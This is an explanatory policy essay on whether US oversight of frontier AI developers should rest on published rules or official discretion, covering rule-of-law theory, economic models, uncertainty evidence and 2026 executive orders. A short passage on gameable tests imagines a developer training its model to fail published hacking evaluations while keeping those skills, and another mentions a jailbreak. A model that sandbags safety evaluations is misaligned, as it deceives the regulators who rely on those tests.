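# Rules or Discretion in Government Oversight of AI Developers

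## What rule-based and discretionary oversight mean

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Governments can oversee these companies by publishing requirements in advance and checking whether the companies meet them, or by leaving officials to decide each case as it arises. Almost every real system of oversight mixes the two, and the proportions matter a great deal to frontier developers because they hire staff and buy computing time long before they have a product to sell. They need to know what the government will allow before they train a model, and again before they release one.

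In 2026 it became much less certain whether the United States would oversee AI developers by rules or by discretion. In June the Commerce Department sent the developer Anthropic a letter ordering it to keep two of its models from foreign nationals. That month President Trump also signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary government review of new models before release. No federal statute deals comprehensively with frontier models, so the executive relied on powers it already had or claimed to have. Critics want Congress to replace this approach with published rules. Defenders of discretion answer that nobody can yet write good rules for a technology that changes so quickly.

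### One requirement in three forms

Suppose a government wants to keep off the market any model that would give serious help to computer hackers. It could write the requirement in at least three forms:

- as a rule: no release if the model scores above X on test Y;
- as a standard: no release of unreasonably dangerous models;
- as discretion: no release if the Secretary objects.

A rule is a legal requirement whose content officials fix and publish before the conduct it governs. If a rule requires a certain score on a test, the developer can run the test itself and know whether it complies. A rule may still be long and technical. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), a much-cited economic analysis, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is set, and only the timing determines whether the law is a rule.

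A standard is a general requirement, such as "reasonable care", whose content a regulator or court settles when applying it to a case. The usual illustration, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), contrasts a numerical speed limit, which is a rule, with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed, which is a standard. Under a standard, the developer first judges for itself what is required, then waits to learn whether the regulator agrees. Earlier decisions, official guidance and competitors' practice give it some idea of what "unreasonably dangerous" means, but there are few of these in a new field.

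Discretion is an official's power to decide a case without being bound by a published test. If a model's release depends on whether the Secretary objects, the developer has no standard to measure the model against and can only ask. The Secretary may be well informed and consistent, and the company's lawyers may learn to predict objections well, but those predictions could fail if the Secretary changes their mind or is replaced.

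The boundaries between these forms are not sharp. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses "principles" for what lawyers usually call standards, and places principles and rules on a spectrum. Regulators typically have limited discretion at the rule end and a lot at the principle end. Standards still differ from discretion. If a regulator stops a model for being unreasonably dangerous, the company can argue that it is not, and a court can decide who is right. If the Secretary simply objects, the company can argue about little except whether the Secretary had the power to object. A rule can also conceal discretion. If the Secretary may change X overnight, or keeps test Y secret, the numerical threshold is of little use to the developer.

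How early a developer can apply a rule depends on what the rule measures. A capability test can be run only once there is a model to test. Capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, as Schuett and colleagues point out, so it makes little sense to impose a duty before training that depends on them. A compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, avoids this problem because a developer can calculate the amount when planning the training run. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk, so Schuett and colleagues treat such thresholds as a first filter to identify developers who must then carry out a fuller risk assessment.

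### Predictability and strictness

Predictability and strictness are different, though people arguing about AI oversight often confuse them. A statute that banned every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would be very strict but almost perfectly predictable, because a developer would know when planning a training run that it could never sell the result. An official who approved ninety-nine models in a hundred and refused the other one without giving a reason would be lenient but unpredictable.

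A developer might sensibly prefer the lenient official, though its customers might not if they had built their business on the one model the official refused. So when a company complains of arbitrary government, one test is whether it would accept the same outcome from a published rule. If it would not, it objects to the strictness, and better procedure will not satisfy it.

Legal philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction. In 1944, the economist Friedrich Hayek called for government by rules that let people "foresee with fair certainty how the authority will use its coercive powers". But predictable rules can still be oppressive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual examples of American slave law before the Civil War and apartheid law in South Africa, which show that officials can draft a law impeccably and apply it evenly even though it is hideously unjust. The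 American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that having to write public, general laws made rulers at least somewhat more reluctant to do wrong, but this claim is controversial, and Fuller himself made it tentatively.

### The tests of lawful government

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller also set out the best-known list of what predictable government requires. Its eight principles are that laws should be general, public, prospective, intelligible, consistent, practicable and stable, and that officials should follow the laws they have announced. Later writers have shortened and rearranged the list. Six tests are most relevant to AI oversight, and each example below describes a breach.

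| Test | What it demands | A breach in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | People can find out what law governs them | The government keeps its hacking test and the pass mark secret from developers |
| Prospectivity | Law applies only to conduct that follows its announcement | An agency fines a company for a March release under a requirement it published in May |
| Generality | Law covers classes of cases and treats like cases alike | An order withdraws one company's model and leaves a rival's equally capable model on sale |
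| Clarity | A reader can work out what the law requires | A ban on "unsafe" models contains no indication of how safe is safe enough |
| Stability | Law changes slowly enough for people to plan | The pass mark moves three times during a single training run |
| Legality | Officials act only where they have clear authority | An agency blocks a chatbot under a statute that Congress wrote for shipments of machinery |

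The item on Fuller's list closest to legality is the requirement that official action match declared law. The definition in the table is close to one from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that used publicity, prospectivity, legality and generality to criticise the June 2026 order.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that law guides both the people who must obey it and the officials who enforce it, and that secrecy defeats only the guidance to the people. A classified benchmark of the kind Executive Order 14409 calls for might therefore keep officials consistent with one another and still leave a developer unable to prepare. Fuller also had a moral objection, writing that to judge people by unpublished or retrospective laws is to show indifference to their power to direct their own lives. That argument is about human dignity and applies awkwardly to a corporation, but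 corporations are still subject to the practical problem that nobody can comply with a requirement they cannot read.

Fuller's principles mostly concern the form of the law and have little to do with how officials apply it. Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, considers this a serious omission and adds a second list. He argues that before government imposes a penalty or serious loss on anyone, it should provide a hearing before an impartial tribunal, a chance to present evidence and confront the other side's witnesses, reasons that respond to the arguments, and some right of appeal. In American law, much of this comes under due process, the constitutional requirement that government follow fair procedure, usually notice and a chance to respond, before it takes away a protected interest. A developer subject to a clear rule could still suffer because a government laboratory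 ran test Y badly, and would then need an independent body to hear its complaint.

Scholars disagree about whether discretion is compatible with the rule of law. The English jurist A. V. Dicey and, later, Hayek regarded wide official discretion as contrary to it. In 1969 the administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis called that view extravagant, arguing that modern government cannot do without discretion and that legislation can authorise and structure it. For example, a law could let the Secretary object only within thirty days, only on grounds of cyber risk, and only with written reasons. The Secretary would still have discretion, but a developer could plan around much of it. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, goes further and counts some law-making at the point of application as an important part of the rule of law. Fuller accepted that general rules do not suit every task of government.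 The tests in the table are therefore a good guide to what predictability requires, but they do not settle how much predictability AI oversight should have.

### The institutions involved

The American disputes mainly involve Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other developers. These companies compete, so a restriction on one can help the others, which is relevant when judging their statements about good regulation.

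The White House acts mainly through executive orders, in which the president directs federal agencies. An order cannot give an agency powers that neither the Constitution nor Congress has granted, and a later president can revoke it at will.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls and can tell a single company by letter that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian AI testing body. NIST had earlier made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing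 and did not include every frontier developer. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, leads the work on the classified benchmark.

Congress can pass a statute that binds both companies and officials, and a later president could not revoke it by order. If somebody sues, the courts decide whether an agency had the authority it claimed and followed a fair procedure. Allied governments have no formal part in these decisions, but an American export restriction can cut off their companies and public bodies from the American models they use.

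### Why the United States has no comprehensive statute

Presidents have acted on frontier AI by executive order while Congress has debated. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of certain powerful models to report to the federal government and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not require official approval before a model's release. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, as the law firm Covington explained in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). Until the Commerce Secretary set other conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

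Even with those numbers, the scope of the duties was debatable. The law firm Covington read the duties as covering only models that also posed a "serious risk" to security and related matters. The order attached that risk test to the category "dual-use foundation model", and another firm, Morrison Foerster, noted in *The AI Executive Order* that the interim conditions did not expressly require a model to be in that category.

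The thresholds were public and announced in advance, but they were not stable. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the president's report to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The scheme had lasted less than fifteen months. In a further order that month, the White House told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

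The new administration's policy was to reduce regulatory burdens. In December 2025 it issued an order aimed at countering state AI laws, and in March 2026 it recommended a single federal approach to Congress, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that repeated attempts at comprehensive legislation had "tripped up over one political obstacle or another".

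A recurring question is whether federal law should override state laws. A House draft of June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would override them for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would also override state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that this draft would give the federal government an express power to block a model it considered unsafe.

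## The economic and legal case for rules announced in advance

An express power to block models would settle who decides, but developers would still want to know in advance which models the government would block. There are three main arguments for setting this out in a published rule. Rules can be cheaper to run, they can encourage investment by binding officials before companies spend their money, and they leave officials less room to reward friends and punish opponents. The arguments rest on different premises, so one can accept any of them without the others, but none guarantees that the government will write a sensible rule.

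### When a rule is worth the cost of writing

Kaplow treats the choice between a rule and a standard largely as a question of when to gather information. To write a rule about AI models' hacking ability, officials have to decide which test to use, what score is dangerous and what exceptions to allow before the first case comes up. With a standard they can put this off, but then the developer has to do the work each time it decides how to act, and the regulator or court has to do it each time it judges what a developer did. Rules therefore usually cost more to write than standards but less to follow and apply.

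In the simplest model, a rule costs less overall than a standard when F < n × s, where F is the extra cost of drafting the rule, n is the number of cases that arise during its life, and s is the saving per case. In a hypothetical example, a rule on hacking tests might cost 10 million dollars more to draft than a standard but save half a million dollars per case in lawyers' fees, expert reports and officials' time. The rule would then be worth writing if it governed more than 20 cases.

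The answer depends heavily on how long the rule lasts. If ten cases arise each year, the same invented numbers give these results:

| Life of the rule | Cases | Total saving | Saving minus drafting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50 | $25 million | +$15 million |
| 2 years | 20 | $10 million | 0 |
| 1 year | 10 | $5 million | −$5 million |
| 6 months | 5 | $2.5 million | −$7.5 million |

The common objection that AI changes too fast for rules is therefore partly a claim about n. The objection is serious, but some parts of a rule can last longer than others. A duty to run a hacking test before release might last a decade while the pass mark changes every year. If updating the pass mark cost 2 million dollars, four cases would be enough to recover the cost. Schuett and colleagues reach a similar compromise through a different argument. They would start mostly with broad principles, write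 some requirements as rules immediately, and add more rules as regulators learn.

Although only a few companies train frontier models, n may still be large, because Kaplow's costs include those of people trying to comply, most of whom never deal with a regulator. A developer might consult a rule dozens of times while building one model, for instance when choosing training data or deciding which customers to serve. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can learn beforehand, at little expense, what it requires. A clear rule might therefore prevent some dangerous releases, a benefit the simple formula leaves out.

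It also leaves out the cost of mistakes. A pass mark could block a harmless model that is good at finding software flaws for their owners to fix, and allow a dangerous one whose skills the test misses. If such errors cost e more per case under the rule than under the standard, the condition becomes F < n × (s − e). In the example above, if e is 0.3 million dollars, the rule saves money only when there are more than 50 cases. If e is 0.6 million, the rule never saves money, because every extra case adds to the loss. Officials can reduce the errors by writing a more detailed rule, but that raises F. With frontier AI, e is probably the hardest to estimate, because officials must choose the pass mark before they have seen the models it will govern.

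Kaplow compared rules with standards, but discretion has different costs. An official who need not give reasons can decide a case at very little cost, while the developer cannot be certain of the outcome however much it spends on lawyers. Discretion may therefore lower the government's costs while raising everyone else's, and a government that considers only its own budget will use too much of it.

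### Commitment before the money is spent

Economists long had trouble explaining why a competent government should bind itself to rules. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, an economics survey, explains that until 1977 discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because an official who liked what a rule required could do it without being bound to it.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that makes the best choice at each moment can end up with a worse result than one that commits to a rule in advance. One of their examples concerns houses on a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built there, but once the houses exist, the best thing to do is protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. The result is worse than if the government had banned building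 at the start. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it is efficient, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

The mathematics is short. In the two-period version, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and social welfare S depends on all four. X₁ and X₂ are the functions that describe how the public's decisions respond to policy and to earlier decisions. An official choosing π₂ in the second period takes x₁ as settled, and so sets

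(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could commit itself at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The first factor is how much the later policy affects the earlier decision, and the bracket is how much that decision matters to society. Discretion does as well as commitment only if one of them is zero, so that either people ignore what the government will do later or their early decisions don't affect welfare. Economists call this the time-consistency problem, and the background paper to the 2004 economics Nobel Prize, which the two men shared, describes it as the article's key insight.

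The argument needs weaker assumptions than it may seem to. The public needs only some idea of how officials will respond to events, and the officials need not be foolish, short-sighted or corrupt. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising this result was, since the problem arises even when households are identical and the government means well.

Suppose training a model costs a developer 1,000, and the model will bring in 1,500 if the developer can release it and nothing if an official blocks it. If the probability of an unforeseen block is p, the developer expects revenue of (1 − p) × 1,500, so it invests only if p is below one third. At p = 0.4, it expects revenue of 900 and does not train the model.

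Suppose instead that the government publishes a rule against releasing models that score above a certain level on a hacking test. The developer's original design would break the rule, but for another 200 it can build one that complies. It goes ahead because it will spend 1,200 and earn 1,500. The developer builds a model under the rule even though the rule would certainly have blocked its original design, which the official might well have allowed.

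The official in this story has made the mistake that Kydland and Prescott describe. When a finished model arrives for a decision, the developer has already spent the 1,000, and the official asks only whether releasing this model would do more good than harm. The official does not consider the models that other developers will decline to train because of the decision.

This does not always favour a rule. Suppose nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous until after training, and the official blocks only models that would do more harm than good. There is then a 40 per cent chance that the model would do more harm than good and be blocked. If the developer's earnings are a fair measure of the social benefit, training is worth 900 and costs 1,000, so the developer is right not to train the model. A published rule helps only if officials can describe the danger early enough for a developer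 to design around it, or if officials would otherwise block too many models.

The risk a developer will accept also depends on how much the model is worth. In general, the developer invests if p, the probability of a block, is below 1 − C/V, where C is the training cost and V the value of release. If the model were worth 5,000 rather than 1,500, the developer would invest at any risk of a block below 80 per cent. Companies that expect enormous returns may therefore invest despite considerable uncertainty, while smaller or more doubtful projects disappear. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if they cannot. The assumption seems more plausible for the largest companies than for a new entrant that has to persuade lenders.

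The flood plain example can just as easily support strict regulation, although people who want lighter regulation often like the commitment argument. A developer might release a risky model quickly, expecting that no official will dare withdraw it once hospitals and banks depend on it. The government would then spend money defending everyone else against misuse, much as it built the levees. A firm ban announced beforehand would prevent this if developers believed it.

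Developers will believe a rule only if it is hard to abandon. President Biden's reporting thresholds did not outlast the next change of president. A statute is more durable, which also makes its mistakes harder to correct. Writing the exceptions in advance is one way to limit those mistakes. In Kydland and Prescott's framework, a rule can make policy depend on circumstances, so it could include an emergency power with published conditions for its use.

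### Favouritism and coercion

The officials in Kydland and Prescott's model are trying to do the right thing, but real officials may want something for themselves, their party or a favoured company. The developer in the earlier example has spent 1,000 on a model worth 1,500. If an official can refuse release without giving a reason, the developer would concede almost anything worth less than 1,500 to avoid losing the whole sum. If it had foreseen a demand worth more than 500, it would not have trained the model. Economists call this kind of pressure hold-up, and it is worst after the money is spent.

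An official might want something other than money, such as a cheap contract for a government agency, the end of a lawsuit, or silence about an unpopular policy. The official doesn't even have to ask if the company can guess. If the pass mark is published, a developer whose model passes can refuse and, if necessary, ask a court to enforce the rule, and a rival with the same score gets the same result. A published pass mark also helps honest officials, who can point to it when a politician asks them to help a friend.

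Critics of the Trump administration say this danger is already real. *Regime Uncertainty*, a Daily Economy opinion piece about the American economy in 2025, alleges that firms could win favourable treatment by contributing to the president's political success. It describes a "pay-to-play environment" of tariffs, government stakes in companies and special exemptions. The accusation comes from an opponent of those policies and covers far more than AI.

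The June 2026 order against Anthropic is a more relevant example. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* noted that the Pentagon was already in a dispute with the company, while a White House spokesman spoke of balancing innovation with national security. The timing does not show that the dispute influenced the order. But without a published test, outsiders have little to check the official explanation against, and a company that has quarrelled with the government will suspect retaliation.

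Announcing rules in advance shifts some favouritism to the stage when the rules are written. A company with good lobbyists can ask for a compute threshold just above what its next model will use, or for a test on which its models do well. Officials can also enforce a neutral rule more eagerly against people they dislike. But rivals can see a skewed threshold before it takes effect and object to it together, while a company facing a private demand from officials has less help.

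Even a rule made in good faith can favor some firms over others. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) describes a study of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, across 61 countries. After the law took effect, profits fell by an average of 8 per cent at firms heavily exposed to EU markets. The effect was larger for small technology firms, while large IT service providers showed no significant decline. A published AI rule could likewise apply the same terms to every developer but impose compliance costs that only the largest can afford.

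### The evidence on policy uncertainty

If the investment example is right, companies should invest less when they cannot tell what the government will do. The best-known test is Baker, Bloom and Davis's *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). They built a monthly index by counting articles in ten large American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and at least one policy term such as "Congress" or "regulation". They divided each count by the newspaper's total number of articles, so that publishing more articles would not by itself raise the index.

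Newspapers are an unusual source for measuring uncertainty, so the three economists checked their index carefully. Following a 65-page manual, teams of students read 12,000 articles and judged whether each one discussed policy uncertainty. An index built from their judgements had a correlation of 0.86 with the computer-generated one in quarterly data. Separate indexes from right-leaning and left-leaning papers also moved closely together, which suggests that editors' politics did not distort the result much.

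They then asked whether uncertainty affects some firms more than others. Using data on more than 21,000 listed American firms from 1985 to 2012, they measured how much each firm depended on sales to the federal government, because a budget fight should affect a defence contractor more than a shoe shop. They compared firms in the same period to exclude the effects of anything, such as a recession, that hit all of them equally.

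The more exposed firms cut back more. The index rose by about 135 per cent between 2006 and 2012. For a firm that sold a quarter of its output to the government, the estimates imply that this rise came with one-time falls of 0.68 percentage points in the quarterly investment rate (the median was 4.2 per cent) and 4.6 points in annual employment growth (the average was 3.4 per cent). Sales showed no statistically significant change, which fits the idea that firms were postponing commitments rather than losing customers.

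For the whole economy, a rise in the index about as large as the one between 2005–2006 and 2011–2012 came before falls of about 6 per cent in investment, 1.1 per cent in industrial production and 0.35 per cent in employment. These figures are much weaker evidence of cause and effect. Bad economic news can both raise uncertainty and lower investment, and when the economists added a measure of consumer confidence, the estimated fall in production shrank by a third to a half. In the abstract of their working paper, Baker and colleagues wrote that policy uncertainty "reduces" investment, but in the published abstract they wrote only that it is "associated with" reduced investment.

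Applying this to AI oversight is also difficult because most of the firm-level evidence concerns government purchases, and a developer waiting for permission to release a model is in a different position from a contractor waiting for a budget. Baker and colleagues also studied uncertainty about financial regulation, which is a closer comparison, and found that it was associated with lower investment by financial firms. But the estimated effect was only about a sixth of that of health-care policy uncertainty on investment by health-care firms, and they found no significant effect on employment in either sector.

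The index also does not distinguish uncertainty caused by government discretion from uncertainty caused by debate over what the rules should be. It rose sharply during the 2011 dispute in Congress over legislation to raise the federal debt ceiling. A long campaign for an AI statute could easily raise uncertainty until the statute passed, even if the statute reduced it afterwards.

The reason is the value of waiting, which Baker and colleagues trace to a 1983 paper by Ben Bernanke. Suppose the developer in the earlier example faces a 20 per cent chance that Congress will ban its model. Training now has an expected profit of 200. If the developer waits for the vote, it can train only if the model is legal, so it has an 80 per cent chance of making 500, an expected profit of 400. Waiting is better unless delay costs more than 200, as it might if a rival released a model first. Under pure discretion,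 the developer has less reason to wait, because the official will not decide until the model exists. It must either train without knowing the decision or give up the project.

Later studies mostly support Baker and colleagues' findings. Equitable Growth's *The unintended macroeconomic effects of U.S. climate policy uncertainty* reports meaningful effects on firms' employment, investment and research spending. Cheng (2025), in *How do firms respond to economic policy uncertainty?*, finds that firms in several countries cut investment in fixed assets when uncertainty rises but spend more on training employees. Firms may therefore respond to uncertainty partly by changing what they invest in.

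The International Chamber of Commerce's *The cost of policy uncertainty on investment* estimates that uncertainty reduced American business investment by 74 billion dollars in 2025, a loss partly hidden by the AI boom. The estimate comes from Oxford Economics' *The Cost of Uncertainty* (2026), which was commissioned by the Chamber, a business lobby. It depends on a model of what firms would have invested in calmer conditions. The AI boom happened despite this uncertainty, which suggests that the largest developers can tolerate a lot of uncertainty about policy in general. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a serious risk that officials would block their own models.

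Medical devices offer a closer comparison with AI models, because companies need approval to sell them. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study that found that the first device in a new category spends about a third longer in the American approval process than the devices that follow it. Part of that gap could reflect the difficulty of assessing something new, but the delay falls when regulators publish objective guidance, which suggests that unclear requirements also contribute. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen also review the wider research, and find that regulation itself has mixed effects while uncertainty about it is more consistently harmful.

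There is little direct evidence about AI. After the June order, the research firm Gartner told clients that the order was the first time a government had blocked a model customers were already using, according to Axios. Gartner warned them to expect more "unpredictable government interventions". The warning gives customers a reason to keep a second supplier, but it does not measure lost investment.

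The most relevant measurements come from Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, who built a newspaper index of uncertainty about AI and estimated how the American economy responds when the index jumps. Share prices fell by about 0.3 per cent, hours worked by nearly 0.2 per cent and wages by about 0.1 per cent, while employment and industrial production barely changed. Reyes attributes this mainly to employers and workers anticipating automation, rather than to firms postponing investment. The index mixes uncertainty about technology with uncertainty about regulation, correlates only weakly with the index of Baker and colleagues, and stops in April 2025. One of its peaks came in October 2023, when President Biden issued his order on AI, even though the order's thresholds were public.

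## The case for leaving the executive free to decide

A published threshold does little to reassure a developer who expects it to change. Defenders of discretion think AI moves so fast that most published requirements would have this problem, and that officials should judge each model using what they know at the time. Some scholars also doubt that statutes restrain presidents much.

### Dangers nobody has listed

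Officials have to name a danger to write a rule against it, but even developers sometimes learn what a model can do only after training it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. They think a company could probably have released a similar model to the public without warning and broken no law. An official with a general power to stop dangerous releases could have acted, even if an official limited to a two-year-old list of dangers might have been powerless.

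The possibility of unforeseen dangers is a good reason to give somebody power to act on them, but not to leave that power without a test. A standard such as "no unreasonably dangerous models" covers dangers that nobody has thought of and still lets a company argue that its model meets the standard. Hacking and biological weapons are known dangers, so a government could write rules for those and keep a broader standard for unforeseen ones. Officials may also miss new dangers, because they cannot object to a danger they don't know to look for.

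### Evidence that officials cannot publish

Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a message showing that a foreign government has found a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Officials might have good reason to restrict the model that day. Having to publish their evidence first could expose the source and alert other attackers.

In *The Credible Executive*, the American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2007) count secrecy among the executive's advantages in an emergency, along with speed, decisiveness and force. They point out that presidents have sometimes been right about threats that the public could not assess. Franklin Roosevelt understood the danger of Nazi Germany long before most voters did, and Truman had to persuade a public that still saw the Soviet Union as a wartime ally.

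But a president with bad motives can make the same claims. Posner and Vermeule call this a dilemma of credibility. It harms honest officials too, because voters who cannot tell whether a president is honest may refuse powers they would gladly give to one they knew was. Likewise, a company that loses its product for classified reasons cannot tell whether the government acted on an intercepted message or a grudge.

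Posner and Vermeule propose that honest presidents accept limits that would hamper a dishonest one. Roosevelt put two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the War and Navy departments, where they were well placed to raise the alarm if he abused his position. Similarly, a president could let a bipartisan panel with security clearances see the evidence behind an order against an AI company. Posner and Vermeule accept that the president would lose some control in exchange for being believed.

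The government can also publish its test while keeping its evidence secret. It could announce that it will suspend any model with a jailbreak that unlocks serious hacking help, and still classify how it learned of a particular jailbreak. And officials have only part of the evidence. Schuett and colleagues note that much of the relevant expertise is in private industry, so an official who decides without hearing from the developer may misjudge what the intelligence means.

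### Tests that companies can game

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run cleanly only during it. An AI developer could similarly train its model to fail the hacking tasks in a published test while leaving it good at others. A more honest company might still do only what the test required and ignore dangers outside it. Companies would find it much harder to prepare for an inspector who can ask for anything.

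Schools deal with this problem by publishing the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. A government could likewise announce which skills it will test, how it will score them and what score is too high, then use new tasks each time. The developer could not rehearse the answers but would still know what standard it had to meet.

Companies can game discretion too, by studying what pleases a particular official, hiring the official's former colleagues, or offering a favour. Volkswagen deceived regulators for years, but the emissions limit was public, so the breach was plain once testers measured the cars' emissions on the road. Cheating would have been harder to prove if officials had approved each car on their general impression.

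### The pace of legislation

Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock, while frontier developers release new models every few months. If every change to a safety test needed an act of Congress, the test would nearly always be out of date.

However, Congress can tell an agency to write and publish the test and keep it current, so the fair comparison is between an agency's rule and an official's letter. The letter is still faster, because agencies normally have to invite public comment before they change a rule. Winter and Bullock note that Congress can let agencies skip this step, though the public then loses an opportunity to object.

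Legislators can also move quickly when they are frightened. Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, recounts a White House meeting on 25 September 2008, during the financial crisis. Officials explained that the central bank had reached the limits of its legal authority. Afterwards the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, went down on one knee to ask the Speaker of the House for legislation, and Congress passed it eight days later. But everybody could see that banks were failing, while a danger from AI might be visible only to a few specialists.

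A law written too early may aim at the wrong thing. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer almost immediately made largely obsolete. Winter and Bullock cite this law to argue that governments are poor at predicting technology and that regulatory systems are hard to change once people have built around them.

An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad law. Waiting to legislate can also lock in the wrong result. Skladany warns in *Adaptive AI Laws* that lawmakers who act too late may face a technology already doing harm and a new set of billionaires ready to capture the regulators.

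### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Compute thresholds show how quickly a precise rule can fail. Suppose that training a model with dangerous hacking skills takes C₀ operations today, and that better methods divide this number by g every year. A threshold of T operations then catches all such models for

t = log(C₀/T) / log g years.

As an invented example, if C₀ is 10²⁷, T is 10²⁶ and g is 3, the threshold works for about 2.1 years. After that, a developer can train a dangerous model without reaching it. If g is 10, the threshold works for only one year. Lowering T to 10²⁵ would double that time in either case, but would cover many more harmless models from the start. As computing power gets cheaper, more ordinary companies also cross any fixed threshold. The rule can therefore restrict harmless models too much while missing dangerous ones.

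A threshold based on money has the same weakness. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill passed by legislators in the summer of 2024 but vetoed by the governor, would have applied only to models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. A few months later, China's DeepSeek released R1, then among the best reasoning models. Winter and Bullock report that DeepSeek apparently spent less than 6 million dollars on the final training run of R1's underlying model. That figure excludes earlier experiments and the later training that produced R1, but the full cost would have to be about seventeen times as high to reach the bill's threshold.

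Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition regularly. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition like this. They think legislators probably added the fixed sum to assure start-ups that the law would reach only very large businesses. Fixing the threshold made it fragile but also reassuring, because an agency that can easily raise a threshold can also lower it to cover smaller companies.

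Still, this is a reason to take the numerical thresholds out of the statute, not to decide separately for each AI model. An agency could announce each new threshold six months before it applied. But frequent updates weaken the economic case for a rule, as Kaplow's model implies.

### Whether politics restrains presidents better than law

Posner and Vermeule (2011) argue in *The Executive Unbound After the Madisonian Republic* that a strong presidency is inevitable in the modern world. They doubt the assumption behind most arguments against discretion, that a statute would hold the president back. According to Samples's summary of the book in *After The Rule Of Law*, Congress hands much of its law-making to agencies, emergencies call for faster action than Congress can manage, and the laws that should restrain presidents mostly fail. Posner and Vermeule regard the War Powers Act of 1973, which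 Congress passed to limit presidents' power to wage war without its approval, as a dead letter. They think the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions, has survived because it is flexible enough to let government do what it needs to.

In their view, presidents are restrained by elections, public opinion and a wealthy, educated population that would not tolerate the worst abuses. They add that an exaggerated fear of dictatorship, which they call "tyrannophobia", does harm by denying presidents powers they would use well. They were writing mainly about terrorism and the financial crisis, but the argument extends easily to AI. A president who withdrew a popular model for no good reason would anger its users and frighten investors, and might back down before any court could rule.

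This works much less well if the public does not know what the president has done. Samples asks how public opinion could control a president who often has to act in secret. Huq examines the mechanism in more detail and finds several weaknesses:

- Officials who reveal abuses risk prosecution and the end of their careers.
- Voters know little about most policies, and cast a single vote on everything a president has done. They tend to judge by the economy.
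- Presidents can move a controversial activity out of sight. When critics focused on the detention of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay, detention operations shifted to Bagram in Afghanistan, which few people were watching.

Even an abuse that voters know about may not decide an election. India's government detained and tortured its opponents during the Emergency of 1975–77, but Huq writes that its programme of forced sterilisation was the main factor in the following election.

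The public would see only some decisions about AI. Millions of people would notice if a chatbot became unavailable, but almost nobody would know if a developer quietly delayed a release after a phone call from an official. The developer might also prefer not to disclose this.

Some evidence suggests that politics can restrain even secret decisions. *Targeted Killing and Credibility Signaling*, a law journal article, argues that presidents adopted internal procedures for targeted killings partly to gain credibility and partly because they feared political resistance or a confrontation with other institutions. But a president can abandon a self-imposed procedure, and presidents have reason to fear other institutions partly because the law gives those institutions powers.

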